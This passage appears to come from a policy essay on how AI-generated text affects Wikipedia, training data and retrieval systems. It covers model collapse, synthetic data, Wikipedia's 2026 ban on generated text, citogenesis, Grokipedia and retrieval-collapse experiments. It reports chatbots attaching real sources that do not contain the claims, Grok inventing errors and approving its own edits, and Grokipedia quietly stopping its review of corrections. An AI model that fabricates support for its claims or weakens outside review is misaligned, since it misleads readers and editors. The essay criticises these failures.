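Most of this research covers a single model that learns from its own output, but web text comes from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) examines what happens when models learn from each other. It represents each model as a point, with an arrow from one model to another if the second learns from the first's output. Sources of real data are points with no incoming arrows.

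In one analysis, a model stays stable if reliable data reaches it and every model it learns from, directly or through other models. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does any model that learns partly from it, even if the second model also has a reliable source. This result implies that a careful developer could suffer if its training data keeps taking in a careless rival's output.

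The result covers regression and related statistical methods, and it assumes that the arrows never change. A real developer can erase an arrow by leaving a rival's output out of its training data. The analysis therefore shows why a company would want to recognise other companies' text, but it doesn't show that today's leading models are on course to collapse. Those models became far more capable while the machine-written share of the web rose from almost nothing. They might have improved faster on cleaner data, but any damage so far has been small enough for other advances to outweigh it.

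### Generated text that developers make on purpose

Developers also deliberately train models on generated text, which they usually call synthetic data. They can decide what it covers and check it before using it. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company Pleias and several universities, reports that many leading laboratories now build such datasets for their own use, and describes a public one called SYNTH.

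The researchers started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from the list of most important subjects that Wikipedia's editors keep. They divided the articles into passages and had specially trained models write about 100 questions for each passage, with answers and reasoning based on it. They varied the difficulty, style and language of the questions because one large model with rotating instructions kept producing similar questions. In a fifth of the examples, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. The dataset has nearly 80 billion tokens.

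They then trained three models of the same design with the same computing budget, one on SYNTH, one on all of English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than the others on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. The other two had received extra training in answering questions, so familiarity with the format doesn't explain the whole difference. SYNTH also drew on the abilities of a stronger model, which was used to train the models that wrote its questions. Models trained on SYNTH did worse on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

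These models had only about 600 million parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. It still shows that a text's origin is a poor guide to its training value. A model's answer based on a known passage can be more useful than the passage alone, while an unsourced page about the same bridge may be worthless.

Training this way requires less web text, but it also makes the developer more dependent on the accuracy of its sources, such as Wikipedia. If volunteers got the opening date wrong, the error could now appear in a hundred exercises instead of one article.

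### Who benefits when developers filter

The evidence partly supports the developers' claim that self-interest will keep their training data good. Developers can keep the text they collected before 2022, remove suspected generated pages from newer crawls and make synthetic data where they need more. Common Crawl's older archives are free, so even a start-up can get billions of pages from before ChatGPT. A developer probably doesn't need a clean web to build a good model, which weakens any argument that bases a duty on fear of model collapse.

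Old archives can't supply new knowledge, though, such as facts about a bridge that opened last year. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* that models are smart because of information people put on the web without AI. If people stop creating knowledge independently, he asked, "what's going to fuel that?" Filtering can find text that people wrote independently, but it doesn't give them a reason to write more.

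Ordinary quality filters are also not enough to keep out machine-written text. Before counting generated sites, He, Ardi and colleagues applied the quality filter from Dolma, an open training dataset, yet a fifth of the remaining sites were mostly machine-written. This is expected, since the filter removes broken, repetitive or list-like text, and language models write tidy paragraphs. Visokay and colleagues found generated text on 30 percent of long pages but only 15 percent of short ones, so a filter that favors long pages could raise the share of generated text.

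A detector does better, but a good one is expensive. He, Ardi and colleagues estimate that a commercial detector able to recognise the newest models' text would have cost over 300 times as much to use as the free one they chose. Large companies can afford that or build their own. Researchers and small developers will often have to accept a dataset with more machine-written text in it.

Filtering works worst for people who write in languages other than English. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, the free detector missed nearly two-thirds of generated text in those languages, while a commercial version missed about 30 percent. On pages that mix English with another language, the free detector would have discarded more than a quarter of the human-written text. A developer who filtered such pages carelessly would lose some of the rare material that is most at risk, according to the theory of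 model collapse.

Even perfect filtering changes only the developer's own copy of the web. When a company drops a false page about the bridge from its training data, the page stays online. Readers can still believe it, chatbots can still retrieve it, and volunteers may still have to check it. Developers have a good self-interested reason to find generated text, but little to help anyone else deal with it.

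## Whether generated text damages Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers were removing false text long before chatbots could write it, and they do most of this work after publication. Anyone can edit nearly any article, and the change appears immediately, so readers may see an error before an experienced editor does. The harm from generated text depends on both how much of it people add and how quickly volunteers find it.

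### How editors catch errors

Wikipedia's main protection is a rule called verifiability. Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, explains it in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). A claim should have a source, and a reader who opens the source should find the claim there. An editor who adds a bridge's opening date has to cite a source that gives the date, even if the date is correct. The rule lets volunteers check each other's work on subjects they know nothing about, since anyone who can get the cited source can look for the date in it.

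On the English edition, trusted volunteers also patrol new articles and flag suspicious ones. When someone damages an existing article, another editor can revert it to the earlier version in seconds. Automated programs called bots revert much of the obvious vandalism. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Geiger and Halfaker showing that damaging edits last far longer when these bots go offline.

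When a whole article has to be removed, administrators can delete it at once if it is a clear violation (speedy deletion). Otherwise, an editor can propose deletion and wait to see whether anyone objects, or open a public discussion.

### Hoaxes and retracted papers

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied how well Wikipedia caught hoaxes before chatbots. They collected 21,218 hoax articles, about invented people, places and events, that editors of English Wikipedia had identified and deleted. Patrollers looked at 80 percent of all new articles within an hour and 95 percent within a day. Editors flagged 90 percent of the hoaxes within an hour of a patroller looking at them.

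About 8 percent of hoaxes survived the first day after patrol, 4 percent survived a month and 1 percent survived a year. A hoax that survived the first day had an 18 percent chance of lasting at least another year. Most of the survivors had few readers, but 24 hoaxes each had more than 10,000 views. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", which never took place, held Wikipedia's "good article" rating for five years.

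These figures somewhat overstate how well the system works, because they exclude hoaxes that nobody has found. Kumar and colleagues also covered only whole-article hoaxes, leaving out false statements inside mostly correct articles because editors have no standard way of tagging them.

Citations of retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn because of error or misconduct, better show how long a bad footnote can last. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 such citations on the English edition and classed 71.6 percent as problematic. Editors had added most of these before the paper was retracted, and added the rest afterwards without a warning. The problematic citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years.

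Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only when an editor removed it or put a warning in the main text, so a reader who checked the reference list may have seen a warning sooner. Even so, citations of retracted papers ought to be among the easier errors to find, because databases list retractions and a program called RetractionBot flags the affected references. Editors tended to correct citations sooner when the bot had flagged them. There is no equivalent list of claims that a chatbot has attached to the wrong source.

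### How much generated text has arrived

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate of the share of new articles that were AI-generated, using 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to flag at most 1 percent of articles written before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 5.36 percent of the new articles, or 4.36 percent after subtracting 1 percent for mistakes. The same subtraction gives about 2.3 percent for Binoculars, so the estimate depends a good deal on the detector.

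The two detectors agreed in flagging 45 of the new articles and none of the older ones, which suggests that most of the 45 were generated. Eight promoted organisations such as small businesses and restaurants, and eight others took one side on a polarising subject. One article described a British estate that was for sale and had supposedly notable former residents. The moderator who deleted it found that its only working link went to a town council page that didn't mention the estate. Other pages seemed to come from people who knew their subject and used a model as a writing aid.

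Bayer, a reviewer for *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, objected in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles* that the study doesn't show how many of the generated pages remained on Wikipedia. Most of the 45 pages the detectors agreed on already carried a warning from an editor or bot, which may mean that the usual checks were working. Bayer also doubted the baseline, because the text of the older articles had been obtained and formatted differently. Both criticisms are fair, but formatting alone seems unlikely to explain why the detectors agreed on those 45 pages, since editors had separately marked some of them as possibly machine-written.

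*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed article content and found that language models had an impact of about 1 percent in certain categories. The share among new pages could still be higher, because most articles are older than ChatGPT. The figure measures influence on the text, so it can't show whether the text is wrong.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

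Wiki Education's programmes bring in about 19 percent of new active editors on English Wikipedia. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it describes running 3,078 new articles from these programmes, all created since 2022, through the AI-text detector Pangram. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8 percent, and none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources by hand.

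They had expected invented sources, but only 7 percent of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification less obviously, because the cited source was real and sounded relevant but didn't contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Two-thirds of the 178 flagged articles is about 119, or nearly 4 percent of everything the participants had created.

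The staff checked only flagged articles, so we don't know how often the students' own writing would fail the same test. People also misread sources and cite from memory. Bayer mentions an AI system for writing articles about genes that produced fewer "hallucinated" references than human editors did. Still, it is hard to believe that nearly every cited sentence in an ordinary student's article would fail.

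From mid-2025, Wiki Education emailed participants when Pangram flagged their text and told them never to paste from a chatbot. Its July 2026 update reports that the flagged share of students' text has fallen since spring 2025 to just above 10 percent. Most alerts concern drafts and exercises. In the second half of 2025, only 5 percent of participants added flagged text to live articles, compared with the roughly 25 percent staff had expected from the earlier trend. Wiki Education has no good way to measure what Pangram misses, so some of the decline may be due to students learning to disguise generated text.

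Better models had not solved the citation problem by September 2026. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, says in the organization's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks ..."

### Why these errors take so long to check

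If a vandal adds an insult to an article about a bridge, an editor can remove it in seconds. Checking a generated article about the same bridge takes far longer, because a volunteer has to obtain and read each source.

Confirming that a source lacks a claim also takes longer than confirming that it contains one. A reader looking for the opening date can stop once it turns up, but has to read to the end to be sure it's missing. If it is missing, the editor has to find a better source or delete a statement that may be true.

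Editors used to save time by giving some trust to anyone who wrote coherently and seemed familiar with the subject. Ross thinks they can no longer rely on those signs because machines now write plausible prose. The signs were never very reliable. When Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax next to a real article and didn't let them look anything up, the participants picked out the hoax only 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They tended to trust well-formatted pages. A chatbot can now supply the formatting and encyclopedic tone for someone who has never read Wikipedia's style rules.

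Editors can avoid much of the checking by asking whoever added the text to do it. Wiki Education's staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to quote the passage behind each claim. If the participant can do so, the text may return. A one-time contributor probably won't reply, in which case the text stays out. The main burden falls on honest writers whom a detector wrongly suspects. That risk is considerable with some detectors. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that even detectors trained for the task averaged only 78 percent accuracy on realistic Wikipedia edits.

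### The March 2026 ban and the clean-up project

English Wikipedia's editors have gradually made it easier to reject text because a model generated it. In November 2025 they adopted a guideline, which Willison quotes, against using language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a broader guideline on writing articles with large language models, which now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. In the months before the vote, administrators had received more and more reports about language models, and "editors were being overwhelmed", according to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

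The rule has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest small corrections to their own writing, provided the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know that language well enough to check the translation. The German edition has gone further and adopted a comprehensive ban, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

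Under the English rule, editors no longer have to show that generated text is wrong before objecting to it, but they still need good reason to think it is generated. Under the guideline, they shouldn't act on style alone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. A high detector score isn't enough for speedy deletion either. When the signs are unclear, editors still have to read the sources.

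WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers founded in 2023, does much of that reading. Its founders had noticed unnatural prose in articles, reproduced the style with ChatGPT and started collecting its catchphrases, as one of them explained in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. Volunteers now also trace who added a passage, look through that person's other recent edits and compare claims with their sources. In an article on a species of beetle, they found citations to German and French works that existed but were off topic, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. The French work was about a different creature.

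One volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for citations that don't match their claims. It makes mistakes, so someone has to check its findings, but it can help editors decide which footnotes to read first. It may be more useful than a better detector of AI-generated text, because it looks for actual faults in the text, including those of careless human writers.

The ban doesn't cover generated text in cited sources, so an editor can write every word by hand and still cite a news site that a model wrote. Under the clean-up project's guide, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, machine-produced sources count as unreliable, and editors should remove or tag them. According to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), the French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that it considers largely AI-generated, and more than 30,000 references on Wikipedia lead to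 2,187 of them. Some of the cited facts are probably correct, but even at two minutes each, checking 30,000 references would take 1,000 hours.

### Smaller language editions

Smaller editions have more to gain from generated text because they lack so many articles, but they also have fewer people to check it. An experienced Korean editor told Song and colleagues that Korean Wikipedia has about 10 percent as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5 percent as many active contributors, so each contributor has roughly four times as many articles to look after.

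A volunteer in the Korean community responded by building WikiVault, with funding from Wikimedia Korea. The tool uses a language model mainly to translate English articles, and it preserves links, citations and page layout. Only 55 editors used it in its first ten months. They made less than 1 percent of all edits but produced 11.1 percent of new articles and 27 percent of added text.

Reviewers couldn't keep up, even though most WikiVault users were experienced. Editors organised extra reviewing and eventually limited the tool's use. Song and colleagues also found that the tool carried over the English edition's choices about what to cover and how, which Korean editors then had to question or adapt. They compared article length, readership, later edits and removals, which don't show how accurate the translations were.

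Korean Wikipedia managed this fairly well, partly because WikiVault tags every edit, so editors could see which ones came from the tool. Users also have to switch the tool on themselves, a step its designers kept so that people wouldn't rush out articles and leave others to clean them up. Text pasted from an ordinary chatbot has no tag. If 55 experienced people with a well-designed tool could add text faster than reviewers could check it, a few careless people with a chatbot could do the same to a smaller edition, and no one would know which pages to check.

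There is less evidence on the smallest editions, but most of it supports the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite work by Kharazian and others showing that a few users can gain control of a small edition and let misinformation persist. 林 reports that Chinese Wikipedia, a large edition, has a clean-up project based on similar concerns, but that parts of it are still placeholders. Brooks and colleagues found lower shares of generated text in new German, French and Italian articles than in English ones, but their detectors worked mainly on English and may have missed more in the other languages.

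Machine translation is especially hard to police. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (November 2026) reports that good machine translations are difficult to tell from human ones. It warns that such text does most harm in languages with little training data, because models may learn a translation system's habits as normal usage. Developers rely heavily on small Wikipedias for text in those languages, so poor translations there could affect later models far more than the same number of poor pages in English.

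### What volunteers cannot do alone

Volunteers on English Wikipedia seem to be coping with the amount of generated text. It made up a small share of new articles in 2024, many of the worst pages had obvious faults, and a rule now lets editors act early.

Editors are probably coping much less well with unsupported claims that look respectable. Such a claim can get through patrol because nothing about it looks wrong, and editors may never check it carefully again. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites a finding by Das and colleagues that half of all articles show no long-term improvement in quality. The studies of hoaxes and retracted papers suggest that an error can stay for years if editors miss it early. Generated claims may be different, but it would be optimistic to assume that editors find them sooner than they find citations of retracted papers,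 which are on a public list.

Wiki Education shows that close supervision can keep most of this text out, but it has paid staff, software that follows each participant's edits, and free access to a commercial detector. About four-fifths of new active editors arrive without any of that. Wiki Education would like a similar system to check every edit on Wikipedia. Such a system wouldn't depend on AI companies' technical help, because the Wikimedia Foundation could pay for it, perhaps with money from developers.

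Developers are much better placed to supply a record of what their models wrote. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, suggests a note on each article's discussion page describing what AI contributed. But many open-source contributors don't declare their use of AI, and if Wikipedia's editors behave the same way, only the company running the chatbot can supply the missing records.

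Developers can also change how their chatbots cite. When a system has fetched a source, it could show the passage that supports each claim, and leave the claim uncited if it finds none. Volunteers can build tools that check citations afterwards, but they can't change the chatbot that a newcomer uses. Checking would also take less work in the chatbot, because the system already has the source open, whereas a volunteer may have to borrow the book.

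A chatbot could also warn people who ask it for a Wikipedia article that the English edition bans pasted chatbot text, and offer to look for sources or gaps in coverage instead. Students in seven of Wiki Education's classes found AI useful for those tasks, and many participants welcomed clear guidance on it. The warning would reach well-meaning newcomers who don't know the rule. It would do little to stop someone who wants an article to help sell a house, so patrollers would still have to find such articles.

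## Circular citation between AI systems and the web

In circular citation, several sources seem to confirm a claim but all go back to one, occasionally to the page that cites them. Writers sometimes take a fact from Wikipedia and are then cited there as a source for it, and an editor who checks the footnote assumes they got the fact elsewhere. Cartoonist Randall Munroe named Wikipedia's version "citogenesis" in 2011.

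### How a claim comes to confirm itself

Suppose someone adds to the bridge article, without a source, that the bridge opened in 1931. A journalist in a hurry repeats the year in a respectable newspaper without mentioning Wikipedia. An editor then notices that the article lacks a source and, following Wikipedia's rules, cites the newspaper. Later writers see that the encyclopedia and the newspaper agree, and take this as confirmation.

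Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* describes how circular citation helped sustain a story about a fictional inventor. In 2011 an anonymous prankster credited the electric toaster to a university friend, Alan MacMasters. Wikipedia's article on MacMasters said he had lived from 1865 to 1927 and studied at the University of Edinburgh. It described a drunken moment of inspiration and included a photograph the prankster had hastily doctored. News outlets repeated the story, and editors cited some of those reports in the article. The hoax lasted until 2022, partly because readers who checked the footnotes would have found real publications.

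In March 2009 someone entered 1991 on Wikipedia as the launch year of the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch that had gone on sale in June 1989. The BBC repeated the wrong year in a 2011 article, and the Guardian and Bloomberg printed it too. Primary sources repeatedly gave 1989 to people who asked, but Wikipedia editors usually treat the BBC as reliable, so the error was hard to remove. In June 2019, with help from watch enthusiasts, the American television station KSNV ran a story about the error, which editors could then cite for the right year.

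Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents* had 43 entries in 2022. In one, Wikipedia named the basketball player Joe Streater for more than six years as a key culprit in a match-fixing scandal at Boston College, although he had stopped playing for the team before the season in question. In another, an anonymous editor invented the nickname "Stalin's bathroom" for a Berlin boulevard. When he tried to delete his joke, other editors restored it because by then it had "reliable" citations. Circular citation can also happen without a prank. In 2019 the editor James Heilman found that DrugBank, an online database about medicines, had copied a lot of text from Wikipedia articles, many of which cited DrugBank.

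Forty-three cases is very few for an encyclopedia with millions of articles, but nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. The list probably favours odd errors such as invented nicknames, which are fairly easy to trace because nobody used them before a certain date. A wrong year for a bridge is harder to spot because it looks as plausible as the right one.

### What three copies are worth

Suppose you think there is one chance in five that the bridge opened in 1931, which is odds of 1 to 4. You then find a source that gives this year, and sources of its kind are four times as likely to give 1931 if it is right as if it is wrong. That multiplies the odds by 4, to 1 to 1. If three writers each looked into the question independently, the odds become

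1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

or 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. But if the second and third writers copied the first, they would have written 1931 whether or not it was true. Their agreement multiplies the odds by 1:

1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1

The date still has a 50 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 1, but a reader who mistakes the copies for independent sources will be 94 percent sure of it.

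Many real cases fall between these two. Suppose a writer copies the first source half the time and does the research the other half. A writer who does the research has an 80 percent chance of giving 1931 if it is right and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. The chance that a second source repeats 1931 is then 90 percent if it is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60 percent if it is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). That repetition multiplies the odds that 1931 is right by 1.5, instead of the 4 it would be if the writer always did the research. Two such sources after the first bring the odds to 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent.

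Whether a person or a machine wrote the page doesn't affect this calculation. A program that read the bridge authority's records itself would count as a separate source, but a journalist who copied Wikipedia would not.

### What AI adds to the loop

Language models greatly increase the number of copies. In the older cases a journalist had to pick up the claim, but now anyone who asks a chatbot for a page about the area can republish it within a minute. Credit also tends to disappear, because a hotel owner who posts text that a model wrote from its parameters can't name the source.

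Paraphrasing then hides the copying. People who copy by hand often leave traces, such as the same odd phrase in six articles, but a model can easily reword the same claim each time. Software that looks for matching passages will not detect these copies.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its chatbot Grok, on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a full comparison of the two, counted 885,279 Grokipedia entries at launch. Some carried Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence, and these were on average 90 percent similar to the matching Wikipedia article. A reader who finds the same opening date for a bridge in both encyclopedias has probably found only one source.

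*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that recent versions of Grokipedia seem to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text. Newly written articles aren't necessarily better, though. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources per article as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them are reliable.

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes two Grokipedia articles about him in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). One merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. He found 32 errors in the other, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Grok seemed to have made up only seven of them from nothing. Wikipedia's much shorter article about him had no errors. Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn something from Grokipedia, because Grok is good at finding details in obscure corners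 of the web.

Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* (Hart, The Verge, January 2026) reports counts from Ahrefs, which sells marketing software. In Ahrefs' test of 13.6 million prompts, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers, or about 2 percent, and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million, or about 21 percent. Google's Gemini cited Grokipedia in around 8,600 of 9.5 million answers, and Perplexity in two of 14 million, so the services differed greatly in how they chose sources.

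*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports that by March, Ahrefs had counted 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia across several AI services and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of 70 to 1. Ahrefs estimated that the ratio for visits from search engines was 1,615 to 1. Grokipedia was therefore much closer to Wikipedia in AI citations than in search traffic.

Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* describes a test in which the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, more than a dozen questions. The model cited Grokipedia nine times, on obscure topics rather than those where people already knew Grokipedia was misleading. The choice of topics is more worrying than the number of citations, because obscure facts have few other sources and a mistake is less likely to be contradicted.

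Citations of Grokipedia seem to have fallen soon afterwards. Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, by a marketing agency that uses Ahrefs data, puts ChatGPT's citations at zero by 28 February 2026. It also reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited Grokipedia 87 percent less in April than at their January peak. The zero is doubtful because the agency puts ChatGPT's highest level at about 26 mentions a day, which is hard to reconcile with 263,000 answers in Ahrefs' own test. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) also noted reports of a drop in both Google and ChatGPT, so the direction is probably right. It isn't clear whether OpenAI chose to reduce the citations or ChatGPT followed changes in search rankings.

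### Grok as its own reviewer

Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found that Grok had made more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself by early 2026. Grok accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people.

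So Grok wasn't especially lenient with itself, and its review had some effect, since it rejected a third of its own suggestions. But we can't tell from these rates whether it accepted the true suggestions and rejected the false ones. A second person who checks a date may know something the first didn't, while a model that checks its own proposal is likely to make the same mistake twice. Its approval should therefore raise the odds that the proposal is true by much less than an outsider's would.

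Grokipedia's review of edit requests later broke down. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) analysed the requests. According to PPC Land's report on the analysis, two automated accounts had made 57.8 percent of the requests in the data and stopped in stages between March and mid-April. People kept sending corrections, but nobody processed them. Several asked Grokipedia to record the undisputed fact that the rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. Until then, any chatbot that retrieved a page could repeat errors that readers had already reported.

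### Experiments with systems that retrieve generated pages

Two teams have tested what happens when a retrieval system starts to fetch AI-generated pages. The model itself never changes, unlike in collapse through training.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) started with questions, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, and pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited when answering them. A model used those pages to answer each question ten times. The researchers then had it expand an answer into an online article, added the article to the sources, and asked the question again. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds.

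The study used 1,019 questions in 1,528 runs, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A run counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, for questions that don't compare named things, when the answers that were compared all paraphrased one another. By this measure, 79.6 percent of runs collapsed. For one OpenAI model, it made little difference whether the generated articles came in quickly or slowly.

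| How generated articles entered | Comparison questions collapsed, start → end | Other questions collapsed, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| They replaced all sources every round | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| They replaced one source per round | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| They joined a pool that the system searched | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

In the Twitch example, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers after five rounds. Many of the first answers named Ninja, but none of the final ones did. xQc went from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them. When Druck and Smith added no generated articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

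The web version of the study, Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, examines the cause. After one round, the model cited articles based on its own answers 38.9 percent of the time they were available, compared with 9.4 percent for other generated pages and 7.4 percent for human-written ones. Articles based on its answers were often more direct and better organised, but they kept an advantage of about 26 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for eight measures of quality. The model seems to favour pages that agree with the answer it would have given anyway, which would mean it is treating its own output as outside evidence.

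Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing agency that Smith founded and runs as chief executive. Companies hire such agencies to make themselves easier to find, increasingly through chatbots, so Graphite gains if clients worry about what chatbots retrieve. It has published its raw data, which makes the results easier to check. A larger problem is that nobody in the simulation wrote anything new, whereas people keep publishing on the real web. Druck and Smith also left out questions with one correct answer, since identical answers to those are desirable. The study therefore concerns lost variety and doesn't show that a chatbot would get the bridge's date wrong.

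Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company Naver, tested accuracy in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions with known answers, collected ten web pages for each through Google, and added one generated article per round for 20 rounds. A small model wrote each article by combining some of the ten pages, much as a content farm might. By the end, generated articles made up 67 percent of the pool, but about 80 percent of the top ten results and more than 80 percent of the citations in the answers.

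Accuracy began at about 68 percent and ended between 68 and 70 percent, depending on how the system ranked the pages. The generated articles were correct more often than the originals (67 against 52 percent), perhaps because a writer who combines several pages can drop a claim that only one of them makes. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". Eight generated articles that agree on an answer contain no evidence beyond the ten pages they were made from, and they may all have taken that answer from the same page. An accuracy test won't reveal this as long as the original pages are mostly right.

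In a second experiment, the generated articles contained deliberate errors. By the last round, they filled 19 percent of the top ten places when a standard word-matching formula ranked the results, but a language model used for ranking kept out nearly all of them. The answering model almost never cited them, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. Current systems may handle planted falsehoods better than honest-looking copies, though the experiment didn't include attackers who adapt to the ranking.

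### References to papers that don't exist

Science should be among the fields best protected from circular citation, because databases list nearly everything researchers publish. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They searched for each title in two databases and then, if they found no match, in Google Scholar. Some references had always gone unmatched because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched rate had risen above its level before language models were widely used.

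The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. The estimated share of references that were invented in August ranged from 0.21 percent in biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) to 1.91 percent in a repository for social science and law. The method can't prove that a model invented any particular reference. But the rate was higher in fields and papers whose wording suggested more use of AI, so models are very likely the main cause.

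Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with invented, untraceable references through journal review, and 85.3 percent of those references remained in the published versions.

Some of these invented references now have entries in Google Scholar, which can list a work merely because a paper cites it. The audit found a growing number of entries with no real publication behind them, so a student who looks up a suspicious title may find it listed. The audit itself accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. It would therefore have missed an invented paper with enough citations, which is one reason to think the estimate is too low.

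An invented title is also the easiest kind of bad citation to detect. Wiki Education's staff more often found real sources that didn't contain the claim, a fault no database would expose.

### What a retrieval system could do differently

The companies that run retrieval systems choose which pages to fetch and how to present them, so they can interrupt circular citation in ways readers can't. At a minimum, they should show their sources. ChatGPT already does, and when The Verge asked about Grokipedia, OpenAI replied that citations let users "explore and assess the reliability of sources directly". That is a fair answer for one doubtful link but a much weaker one for three links that agree, because a reader can open all three, find the same date on each, and still not learn that two copied the third.

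A better system would count copies once. Developers already remove near-identical pages from training data, and they could group search results in a similar way. Paraphrased copies are harder to group. Software can compare meaning instead of wording, but two independent accounts of the same bridge will also be similar in meaning. As Graphite notes, agreement sometimes reflects a real consensus. A system that merged independent sources would make users doubt well-established facts. When it's unclear whether sources are independent, the system could at least show users that several pages give the same year but may share a source.

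Preferring original sources would help with dates like the Casio's, where people who asked primary sources got the right answer. For the bridge, the original might be the highway authority's record or a newspaper from the opening day. But many originals are offline or behind a paywall, and some are self-serving, like a company's account of its own safety record. Tracing a claim back also means fetching more pages, which makes answers slower and more expensive and adds to the load on servers that crawlers already strain. It seems reasonable to ask for this only when a question is important or the sources conflict.

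The last candidate is to stop treating generated reference works as independent evidence. This is easy when a site is openly written by a model, as Grokipedia is. A chatbot could still use such a page to find sources, then read and cite those, which would keep the benefit Adair sees in Grokipedia. The rule is much harder to apply to the rest of the web. When Graphite tested ChatGPT in June 2026, it counted 42.7 percent of the cited pages as at least partly generated, though it relied on a detector and asked the kind of questions marketers care about. Detectors would also miss an article that a person wrote by hand from a chatbot's answer, even though it adds no more evidence than the answer pasted in directly.

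One objection is that these duties turn developers into judges of sources. OpenAI told The Verge that ChatGPT tries to draw on a broad range of sources and viewpoints. If it gave less weight to Grokipedia, a competitor's product whose owner says Wikipedia is politically slanted, people could reasonably suspect both commercial and political motives. If a system wrongly labeled a small publisher's site as a copy, the site might lose its readers without the publisher ever finding out why.

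But a company that retrieves ten pages out of millions is already judging sources, usually by rules that nobody outside can see. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity differed in how often they cited Grokipedia, which shows how much those choices matter. Counting copies as a single source also requires less judgement than the objection suggests, because the system has to work out where a claim came from, not whether it is true or whose politics it suits. The same rule would apply to a site that copied Wikipedia and shifted its politics to the left. Excluding a site altogether is a much bigger step, so a company that does it should publish its criteria and give the site a way to contest the decision.

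## Whether AI use takes readers, editors and money from the commons

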